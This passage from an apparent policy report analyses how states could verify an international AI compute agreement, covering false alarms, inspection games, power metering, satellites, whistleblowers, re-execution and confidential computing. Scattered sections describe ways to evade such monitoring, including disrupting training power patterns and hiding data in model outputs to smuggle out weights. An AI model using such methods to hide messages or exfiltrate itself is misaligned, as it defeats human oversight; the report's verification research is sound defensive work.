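Checks can also raise false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at a small value, such as 1 percent. At that rate, 149 independent checks on a fully compliant state have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁹).

Under Bayes' rule, a verifier who gets an alarm should multiply the odds that the rival is cheating by the probability of an alarm if the rival cheats, divided by its probability if the rival complies. In the example, with a check that never misses, a random check on a cheating state raises an alarm 2.98 percent of the time (2 percent from the secret run and 0.98 percent by mistake), against 1 percent on a complying state. An alarm on one random check therefore roughly triples the odds. The two officials in the previous section put the chance of cheating at 5 percent and 60 percent.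 After such an alarm, they should raise their estimates to 14 percent and 82 percent.

If the verifier makes all 149 checks and exactly one raises an alarm, both officials should lower their estimates of the chance of cheating, one to under 1 percent and the other to 18 percent. A cheating state would produce 4.4 alarms on average and a complying one 1.5, so a single alarm is more likely if the state is complying. A minister who announces that "the inspectors found something" therefore tells the public very little unless the minister also says how many checks they made.

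The verifier could accuse its rival only after five alarms. That would reduce the risk of a false accusation to about 2 percent, but also cut the chance of catching the 20,000-chip run to 46 percent. Checking the flagged chip again by a different method works better. If the second method makes its mistakes independently and also has a 1 percent false alarm rate, a second alarm raises the first official's confidence from 14 percent to 91 percent. The second check can only work if the secret work is still running or has left a record.

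Watching every chip all the time makes the problem much worse. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a million chips would raise more than 110,000 alarms an hour. Busy chips might raise more, because the chip was busy with queries for only about half an hour of the test, too little to rule out a rate of about six alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during ordinary, undeclared non-AI computing.

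*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a survey of the mathematics of inspection, argues that international inspectors cannot fix a false-alarm rate by convention, as medical researchers can, because a false alarm may seriously harm both the inspector and the wrongly suspected state. The survey therefore includes those losses explicitly when working out the best inspection plan.

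### When cheating stops paying

Catching a violation matters less if the prover never tries one. Let G be what the prover gains from a secret run that nobody notices, and L what it loses if caught. (In the previous section, L was the verifier's loss.) If complying counts as zero, cheating brings (1 − P)G − PL on average, which is negative when

P > G / (G + L)

Suppose the run would bring a few months' advantage, and losing the agreement and facing retaliation would hurt the prover three times as much as that advantage would help it. A 25 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter it, and 15 random checks provide that chance. If the prover instead expects a lasting lead worth 99 times what it would lose, the required chance rises to 99 percent, which takes 228 checks. If the lead is worth 999 times the loss, the required chance is 99.9 percent, which takes 342 checks.

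Even with extra checks, a real system is unlikely to reach 99.9 percent, because some disguises will work and some chips will be missing from the list. With the first section's invented 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the prover has a reason to comply only if its loss from being caught is at least 2.3 times its gain from cheating undetected. Krass thought a 30 percent chance might deter a cheat, but it would do so only under that condition.

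The formula also assumes that a prover loses its gain when it is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a stricter condition, in which a firm keeps the benefit of breaking the rules even if it is caught, so it complies only if that benefit is less than the detection probability times the total loss. A state that has already finished its secret training run may likewise keep the model. In these cases the chance of detection must exceed G/L, and if the gain exceeds the loss, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

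For this reason, the mathematical paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, which is the longest a violation can last before detection comes too late to meet the agreement's aims. In the example, the critical time is at most three months, and it is shorter if the prover can use a half-trained model.

### A violator who plans ahead

The calculations so far assume that the secret run is a fixed 2 percent, but a real prover would choose when and where to cheat with the checks in mind. The branch of mathematics that deals with this began with arms control in the 1960s. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that it may have an interest in breaking. The inspector looks for a plan that makes compliance the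 better choice for that party. Quality control uses similar calculations but doesn't have to account for anyone deliberately evading inspection.

In a small example from Avenhaus and Krieger, a full stocktake at the end of each year finds any violation for certain, and the inspector can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The violator wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. If the extra visit always comes after the first quarter, the violator starts just afterwards and stays undetected for nine months. Always making the visit at mid-year cuts this to six months.

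The best plan is to choose the inspection date at random, with a probability of one third for the end of the first quarter, one half for the end of the second and one sixth for the end of the third. The violator can then expect at most five and a half months before detection, whenever it starts. Equal probabilities would allow six months, the same as always inspecting at mid-year. Calculating the probabilities is therefore worthwhile, though it gains only two weeks in this case. This gain disappears if the violator can wait to see whether the inspector has come before deciding what to do, because the best achievable figure is then six months again.

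The inspector can use this plan without knowing whether the violator finds cheating worthwhile, because the same odds are best either way, as long as the violator's gain is proportional to the time it stays hidden. Whether the violator complies then depends only on whether the penalty exceeds 1.83 times its gain per quarter, which is what it would gain in five and a half months.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) add in *Inspection Games* that an inspector can act first by announcing its strategy and committing to it. Without a commitment, an inspector who believed everyone was complying would be tempted to save money by skipping inspections, which would make cheating worthwhile again. In an AI agreement, the verifier could publish how many chips it will check each month but keep secret which ones until the last moment.

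A planning opponent also affects how inspectors should divide their effort between two parties. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that inspectors should cover both parties when each extra unit of effort adds less than the last, as with the random checks above. When effort is useful only in large amounts, they should concentrate on one party, chosen at random. For example, if an investigation is useless unless it is thorough, always assigning half the inspectors to each party could waste much of their time.

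### How nuclear inspectors set their numbers

To turn all this into instructions for inspectors, the IAEA starts from the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

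Inspectors must check nuclear material more often if a state could quickly turn it into the metal parts of a weapon, because they would have less time to find a diversion. The IAEA estimates that this conversion would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors then choose a detection probability. The common levels are 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high), which in the AI example would take 12, 35 and 114 checks. Nuclear safeguards, often the model for AI proposals, thus routinely run individual checks with a fair chance of missing. The IAEA warns that what its inspectors achieve may be lower still, because the levels cover only the chance of selecting a bad item. To find the sample size, it uses

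n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up, where N is the number of items, D the number that a state would have to tamper with to divert the amount in question, and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them. This is the sum that sent the inspector to 78 of the 100 data centers.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply similar arithmetic to a store of spent fuel in 100 sealed casks. Each cask contains 19 fuel elements, each with about one significant quantity of plutonium, so a thief needs to open only one cask. To find a broken seal within six months on average, inspectors can visit once a year and check 84 seals, visit twice and check 50 each time, or visit three times and check 46 each time. The single visit requires the fewest checks a year (84, against 100 and 138) and the least travel. But checking 84 seals at five minutes each takes seven hours, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for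 seals.

The IAEA also compares the amount of material that should be present with the amount inspectors measure. Compute accounting would do the same for chip time, and measurement error would limit how small a shortfall it could detect. Detecting a 2 percent shortfall 90 percent of the time, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, requires the typical error (one standard deviation) in the total to be no more than about half a percent. Taking more readings reduces random errors but doesn't correct an instrument that always reads low.

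For a long time, these goals mainly concerned declared facilities, and no sampling formula covered undeclared sites. In the early 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in some states with full safeguards agreements, the IAEA started a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

The numbers also don't account for how much a particular state wants a bomb. Choosing a detection probability for one state means assuming something about its gains and losses, and no single probability suits several states that want different things. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway, and that the American statistician Carl Bennett accused them of wanting "a technical solution of a political problem". *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty,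 2011) treats the related question of how to divide inspectors among states as a game with many players. A two-party AI agreement has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a secret run may be worth far more to one side than to the other.

### What independent layers add

A verifier with several methods can hope that one catches what another misses. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the violation is

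P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. The second method adds 25 percentage points and the third adds 12.5. Six such methods would reach 98.4 percent, which is why the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe as "largely independent" are attractive.

The methods are not fully independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, six would be no better than one. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that the prover has a trick that defeats every method, and that each method still works half the time overall. The chance that at least one works is then 76 percent with three methods and just under 80 percent with six. The last three add only four points, but would add eleven if all six were independent.

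Several of the proposed layers depend on the same equipment or people. Network taps and analog sensors would probably both rely on trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a flaw in the clusters could make both fail. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same people. Adding a whistleblower program to network taps should therefore help more than adding a second device that sends its data to the same cluster.

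The formula also applies only to methods that could catch the same violation. Three methods that each monitor only declared data centers do not give an 87.5 percent chance of detecting a hidden one.

### When to stop

A verifier should keep adding checks until the next one costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If q is again the chance of an attempt, H the harm if the run goes unnoticed, and c the cost of a check, then after n checks the next is worth making if

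q × H × f × (1 − f)ⁿ > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance of an attempt that would cause $100 billion of harm. Each check costs $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of detecting the attempt, so the first check prevents an expected $200 million of harm. The verifier should stop after 263 checks, when the chance of detection is 99.5 percent, because the next check would prevent less than $1 million of expected harm. The verifier should also count false alarms. If each one costs $100 million in inquiries and lost goodwill, a 1 percent false alarm rate adds $1 million to the cost of every check, and the verifier should stop after 228. Exposed secrets and lost computing time should be counted too.

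Rough guesses are good enough for most of these inputs. If the harm is ten times greater than the verifier thought, it needs only 114 more checks. Being wrong about where the prover would cheat matters far more. If the chance of finding a hidden data center can't be raised above 30 percent, 18 random checks on the declared chips give the same chance of catching cheating there. A few more are justified because building in secret is expensive, but most of the checks from there up to 263 would add little, since the prover would cheat in a hidden data center instead.

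Gan applies a related rule to a pause in frontier AI, using a worked example in which growing computing power makes deterrence more expensive each month. The two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. Gan assumed what each country gains and loses, and counted the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose.

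Nobody can measure those gains and losses well. Avenhaus and Krieger write that in many applications inspectors can estimate them "only very roughly or not at all", and the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. For AI, the loss from being caught is especially unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their review of proposals does not specify what response would follow a violation or deter one.

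Some of the technical inputs are just as uncertain. Kimpson did not test a prover who adapts to the detector, and the overlap between layers will remain a guess until someone builds several of them and tries to defeat them together. The estimated chance of finding a hidden data center, on which everything else may depend, rests on very little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis for their claim that a verifier could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. They accept that the analysis shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish how small a facility would have to be to escape detection.

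## How much can power meters, satellites and staff reports establish?

Two states that wanted to start checking each other within months could fit power meters to data centers, study satellite images and talk to each other's staff. These checks need little new technology and hardly slow the chips. The states could not count on having secure chips or proven network taps that soon.

### Why energy does not reveal computation

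Every operation on a chip uses some energy, so an electricity meter looks like a natural way to count operations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected that a fairly accurate energy figure for a data center would convert into a reasonable estimate of its computation, though perhaps only precisely enough to reveal large violations. The trouble is that some operations use far more energy than others. A chip's power draw is

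power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

where the overhead covers everything that doesn't depend on computing, such as cooling and current that leaks through the circuits. The meter gives only the total. Many cheap operations and a few expensive ones can produce the same reading.

Kimpson and colleagues ran 60 versions of one matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 to measure how much the energy per operation varies. The lowest figure was 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the highest was 19.5, about 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from the number format, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to about 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two, because circuits use energy when their bits change. Where the chip kept its data changed it by only 4 percent, though this would probably matter more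 in work that moves a lot of data. Supply voltage also matters, by an estimated factor of 1.5, but the researchers couldn't control it on the machine they used.

A more accurate meter would not help, and neither would watching for longer. The calculation below already assumes a perfect meter.

### The margin of error

Suppose declared work could honestly have used anything between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. A verifier has to accept any total within that range. If the work really used 1.10, the verifier cannot say what happened to the rest of the energy it allowed for, and some of it could have gone into other computation. But other computation would also have needed time on the chip. The margin of error is therefore the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

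β = min[ (h(a − b) + w) / m , g(1 − h) ]

- β is the most undeclared computation that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full capacity in the declared number format.
- h is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses.
- a and b are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could have used.
- w is the uncertainty about overhead, divided by the number of operations the chip could do at full capacity.
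- m is the least energy that an undeclared operation could have used.
- g is the number of undeclared operations that fit into the time of one declared operation.

For the A100, a − b is 1.09 picojoules, w is 0.13, m is 0.51 and g is 2. More declared work means more energy whose use is uncertain but less free time, so the energy limit rises with h while the time limit falls. The two limits are equal when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

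For a meter on this chip, the true figure is between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper limit is cautious because it sets every unknown to its worst value at once, a combination that may not occur in any real workload. The lower limit comes from the experiment in the first section, in which runs with matched energy differed by 41 percent of capacity.

Even the 1.16 figure holds only if the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. The table shows how further information and assumptions reduce it. Each row keeps the information and assumptions from the rows above. The last column applies the same share to the million chips in the running example.

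| What the verifier adds | β | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 | 1,160,000 |
| Re-execution of the declared work | 0.34 | 340,000 |
| Assumption that undeclared work resembles a real AI model | 0.071 | 71,000 |
| Assumption that the chip never had the low overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | 59,000 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work should use, which narrows a − b from 1.09 picojoules to an assumed 0.05. Kimpson and colleagues based that assumption partly on four A100s that agreed to within 2 or 3 percent. They estimate that β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34 if the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer. Re-execution helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, which determines their voltage. No method of observing the clock speed is ready to use, and without one β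 stays at about 1.

The next reduction comes from raising m. The 0.51 picojoule figure came from multiplying zeros, which does nothing useful. When the researchers ran part of a trained language model instead, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, though they don't claim that all useful computation uses that much energy. Ruling out a cold chip then narrows the overhead range from 41 watts to 31.

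These last two steps are assumptions about the undeclared work and the chip's condition, and neither can be confirmed from the meter's readings. If a state doubts them, the best figure it can use is 0.34, and only after someone solves the clock problem.

### Would a meter catch the 20,000-chip run?

The most favourable figure in the first section, about 59,000 chips, is almost three times the violation. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would halve that to about 30,000. If the verifier knew the overhead exactly, the formula would still give 19,600, just under the violation and nearly twice the 10,000 chips that Baker and colleagues' safety margin would require.

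This comparison makes the meter look better than it is. Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical peak, according to Baker and colleagues, so a three-month run on 20,000 chips would use closer to 1 percent than 2 percent of the state's peak capacity.

This is only an illustration. The measurements come from single chips of one model, and the researchers read the energy from a counter on the chip. A verifier would instead use an outside meter, which also picks up other equipment. The researchers have no version of the formula for a whole facility. Random errors would partly cancel out across a million chips, but these errors might not, because one operator decides what all the chips run.

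A meter is much better at checking idle chips. If no work is declared, h is zero, and the formula gives 0.26 without any of the additions after the first row. If a state listed 20,000 chips as idle and ran them at full capacity, the meter should show it.

### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues describe another form of compute accounting, which uses time instead of energy. The verifier counts the hours that chips were active and compares them with the hours the declared work should have taken:

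hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here means the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest state manages 45. The declared work then accounts for only 90 percent of the chip-hours, and the time of 100,000 chips seems to be missing. To notice a 2 percent violation without accusing honest states, the verifier must know the achievable efficiency to within about one percentage point.

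That is difficult even for a company measuring its own work. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, probably because of temperature. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could help the prover become as efficient as the formula assumes, perhaps with compensation, but the verifier would then be giving technical help to a rival.

### One sensor per chip, per rack or per building

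Sensors closer to the chips give cleaner readings, but the verifier needs many more of them. The table covers a hypothetical case of 100 equal data centers with 50 chips per rack.

| Position | Sensors needed | What the reading includes | Evidence on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 1,000,000 | One chip | Measured on single chips |
| Each rack | 20,000 | Chips, other processors and network equipment | Larger errors expected, size unknown |
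| Each building | 100 or a few hundred | Everything, including cooling | Simulated for recognising training |

Baker and colleagues say a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a building's power use. Metering each chip precisely may require redesigning servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. They suggest one sensor per rack as a compromise for states that can accept larger errors.

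A rough calculation shows that a building's power meter could miss a small secret run. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of a facility with 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at about 10 megawatts. The chips themselves account for 7 of those, using Scher and colleagues' figure of 700 watts each. A secret run using 2 percent of the chips' power would draw 0.14 megawatts. If the verifier's estimate for the other 3 megawatts were off by 5 percent, the error would be 0.15 megawatts, slightly more than the secret run's draw.

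Sensors can also detect the pattern of the work, which avoids having to count operations. Kimpson's chip monitor did this with almost 200,000 readings a second. A building meter can't measure such fine detail, but it may still be able to distinguish training from answering queries. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power rises and falls about once a second, whereas chips answering queries have no steady shared rhythm.

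Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a building meter and searched its readings for this rhythm, using a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. The method recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. A prover who disrupted the rhythm could escape notice in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, training with the disruption also needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

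Checking 100 buildings every day for three months at that false alarm rate would produce about nine false alarms, which inspectors could follow up. Such daily checks are a much more promising use of a cheap meter than estimating total computation.

The method suits only some versions of the violation. In the simulation, the training run to be detected had 90 percent of the peak computing power behind the meter. Four smaller training runs, with a little over 1 percent each, were part of the background whether or not the large run took place. A secret run that filled two buildings would resemble the simulated case, but one that took 2 percent of the power in every building would look much more like the background. The method is also of little use in a building that has already declared a training run, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Nobody has yet tried it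 on a real facility with many chips.

### Satellites and other national technical means

Verifiers can't use a power meter to check a building they don't know exists. To find hidden data centers, states would at first rely mostly on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools they use without the other side's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues count satellite images, electricity-use data, customs records and monitoring of large payments among these means.

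States can start quickly because they already have the satellites, customs offices and financial investigators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as feasible in under a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the analysis of trade data as possible now. The extra work mostly takes analysts' time, and the prover's chips keep running as before. An agreement could help by banning interference with satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest such a ban, modelled on the START nuclear treaty.

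Ordinary satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Infrared images can show whether a data center is in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes combining images with permits and company statements to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. For one site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts power at 237 megawatts and computing capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images are valuable as a check on what companies publish about themselves.

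But that site is ten times larger than the one in the running example, and Google doesn't hide it. The example's 20,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, so a site of this size would not stand out by its electricity use. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss obscure sites, and that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Electricity records also help little when a site generates its own power or the utility won't cooperate.

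Even after finding a data center, analysts would struggle to tell what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Someone would have to visit the site, which requires the other state's permission.

Inspectors can also use trade records to look for the chips instead of the building. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors to check that states had declared all the chips they bought. In the example, the records would have to be complete to within 2 percent. Customs data would also miss chips made and installed in the same country, which is a serious gap if the rival has its own chip industry.

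No one can reliably estimate the chance that these methods would find a hidden data center, because that would require knowing how many hidden ones there are. A government could test its analysts on sites it already knows about, but most of those were never hidden, so the results would be too optimistic. Intelligence agencies may do better than public sources suggest, but they would have good reason not to reveal it, and other countries can't easily check what they report. Still, Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

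### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data center from satellites would usually require more contractors and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The same is true of attempts to defeat meters or other devices.

In the whistleblower program that Baker and colleagues outline, the prover regularly sends relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. All visits last the same time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Employees can privately read what their employer has declared about their work and say whether it is accurate. This lets them report that a team never did the work listed under its name, even if they don't know of a violation. Both sides agree in advance on what employees may discuss.

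Interviewers could use the same meetings to look for signs of lying, such as someone contradicting a colleague or failing to describe the job they supposedly do. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Both methods are cheap because they mainly need offices, interviewers and agreed rules, and both have a long record in other fields. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement. Rewards can attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a claim.

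Exposing a secret state program is much riskier than reporting a bank. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a possible incentive, but they don't know whether any incentive would be enough if the state made a serious effort to recruit loyal people and tell each of them very little.

The formula for random checks also gives the chance that someone reports a violation, if everyone who knows about it has the same independent chance of reporting it. With 287 people and a 1 percent chance each, the chance of at least one report is 94 percent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, it falls to 25 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a secret training run, and past cases can't settle it because secrets that were kept don't appear in the records. People who work together also tend to stay silent together, which makes the true chance lower than the formula gives.

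This limits what a verifier can learn from hearing nothing. Suppose the chance that a violation would be reported within three months could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. After three months without a report, the trusting official from the earlier example should lower their suspicion from 5 percent to between 2 and 4.5 percent. The suspicious official should go from 60 percent to between 38 and 57 percent. A report would be far more useful, especially if inspectors could learn from it where to look.

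### Fewer people to ask

Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's list for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centers.

Baker and colleagues warned in July 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, and AI systems have since taken over more of the work. Kimpson and colleagues used language models to help write and debug the code for their A100 measurements. If a secret run that once needed 287 people needed only 30, the chance of a report in the example above would fall from 94 percent to 26 percent, even if each person were as likely to speak as before. A state could also vet 30 people for loyalty more carefully than 287.

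One proposal is to require automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that behaviour or leave it out from the start, but it would need people to do this, and those people could report it.

Automating AI research would have less effect on the number of people who pour concrete, install cooling equipment, deliver chips and guard the site. A hidden data center would still need many of these workers, though a secret run inside a declared one might need few. Staff reports may therefore keep more of their value for finding hidden sites, where power meters don't help.

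## How much does stronger proof slow computation?

Power meters and interviews leave the chips free to work. Checks that establish more about what the chips computed usually take some computing power away, either by slowing every chip a little or by using other chips to repeat or prove part of the work. A state can count both losses in chips. If a method slows all one million chips in the example by 5 percent, the state loses the work of about 50,000. If a method checks only part of the work, the loss is roughly

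chips lost = N × s × k

where N is the number of chips, s is the share of the work that the verifier checks, and k is the computation a check takes as a multiple of the original work. Re-running work has a k of 1, hence the first section's figure of 10,000 chips for re-running 1 percent of everything. The fastest cryptographic proofs have a k of around 50, so proving the same 1 percent would take about 500,000.

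### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can't check a training run by repeating it from the start and comparing the finished models. Two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end in different models that are equally valid, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out. But a few training steps that start from the same saved state, and use the same data in the same order, give the same result apart from tiny rounding differences. Re-execution therefore works on short segments:

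1. During training, the prover regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the state of the run, and logs the data it used in between.
2. It immediately sends the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and changing the data later would change the code.
3. After the training, the verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The prover loads the checkpoints, data and code for those segments into a trusted cluster.
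5. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, runs each segment again and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

An earlier scheme called Proof-of-Learning keeps records of this kind, according to *OVIG* (2026). The prover must send the hashes before the verifier chooses which segments to check, or the prover could prepare honest records for only those segments. Checking model outputs works the same way, except that the cluster repeats a query with the same settings and random numbers.

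Random sampling requires re-running far less than 1 percent of the computation, since the earlier table shows that 149 checks are enough for 95 percent confidence. If each check re-runs ten minutes of a job on 20,000 chips, all 149 would take about 500,000 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 230 chips could do this in three months, spending about 15 hours on each ten-minute segment.

However, a prover could design its code or data so that a partial re-run looks right even though the declared work was a sham. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the open research problems.

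Even if every declared job replays correctly, the chips may have done other work, so the verifier still needs compute accounting. Replaying a job helps because the verifier can time it, although 230 chips can't reproduce the network delays of 20,000.

### Making results repeatable

Chips round their results after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the low-level operations run in another order. Because of this, an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. The verifier can either accept near matches or require the prover to make its results exactly repeatable.

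Accepting near matches lets the prover hide data in a model's output. Cankaya and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). If a cluster of 200,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens per chip per second, it could send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second. At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days through answers that look ordinary.

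Model outputs are getting easier to reproduce exactly. Many fast systems already give identical results when the chips, low-level programs and batch of queries are the same, according to Cankaya and colleagues. They say the Chinese developer DeepSeek published programs in 2026 that keep results identical even when the batch changes, with a "supposedly minimal" slowdown. The verifier would need a log of all these conditions. For training, *OVIG* still describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy in systems optimised for speed.

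The size of that slowdown matters a great deal because it affects all the work, not just the sample. If repeatability slowed every chip by 1 percent, the state would lose the equivalent of 10,000 chips, more than 40 times as many as the trusted cluster needs to re-run the 149 segments.

### Confidential computing on one chip and on several

Confidential computing encrypts data as it enters and leaves the chip. If the program that the chip attests to also keeps a log, the verifier has a reason to believe the log. This avoids re-running the work, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and its maker.

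*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The table gives the results from June 2026 and applies each performance loss to a million chips. Inference means using a finished model to answer queries.

| Work | Model size (parameters) | B200 chips in use | Loss of speed | Equivalent loss out of 1,000,000 |
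|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | 72 billion | 1 | Under 1% | Under 10,000 |
| Inference, tuned software | 229 billion | 4 | About 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Inference, tuned software | 229 billion | 8 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| Inference, untuned software | 8 billion | 1 | 35–39% | 350,000–390,000 |
| Training | 41–43 billion | 8 | 10–13% | 100,000–130,000 |

Under confidential computing, the chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each instruction from the server's main processor takes about 16 microseconds to send instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate instructions for each step of text generation, confidential computing made the step 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions into one reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. Bundling can't remove the time spent encrypting the data that chips send one another, and chips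 exchange a lot of data during training.

If the state used half its chips for training and half for inference, and the eight-chip figures held for all of them, it would lose the work of 65,000 to 80,000 chips. That is three to four times as many chips as its rival would use in the secret run the state is trying to rule out. If both states lost the same share, neither would fall behind the other, but both would lose ground to countries outside the agreement.

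The loss could well be higher in a large training run. A run on 20,000 chips would need 2,500 eight-chip servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to handle under confidential computing. Confidential computing also disables some of the timing and profiling tools that engineers use to make software faster.

Published figures need some care too, as one early test showed a 16 percent performance loss on a job that really loses 2 percent, because a previous job had left the chip in a bad state. For the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that data transfer was an important source of delay.

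Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slows computation but did not test whether it works. *OVIG* cites recent attacks on AI work inside trusted hardware and calls attestation by the chip important but incomplete evidence. A state also has little reason to rely on signatures from a chip that its rival's companies designed.

### Network taps and the Secure Gateway Device

Network taps only copy passing data, so they hardly slow the chips. The most detailed recent design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world.

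The device computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the prover to load the matching data into a trusted cluster, which repeats the work and checks that the hash is the same. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat per check. In the extreme case of one hash a month, a single check would mean repeating a month of computation.

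The device also removes hidden messages. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a code, using random numbers that both sides help generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would generate 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) of traffic a second if the system sent each token separately in about 200 bytes of packaging. They also calculate that a mid-range programmable chip could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13 percent of its circuits. The million AI chips in the example would need about ten times the hashing capacity, spread over many devices. Holding packets to fix their timing would delay answers by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, but the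 AI chips could keep working in the meantime.

So far the design exists only on paper and in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of the calculated load. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, so the speed looks achievable. Nobody has yet combined the parts into a working device or had specialists try to defeat it. The trusted cluster that replays the data is a separate project, as is sealing the building against radio signals and messages sent through power lines.

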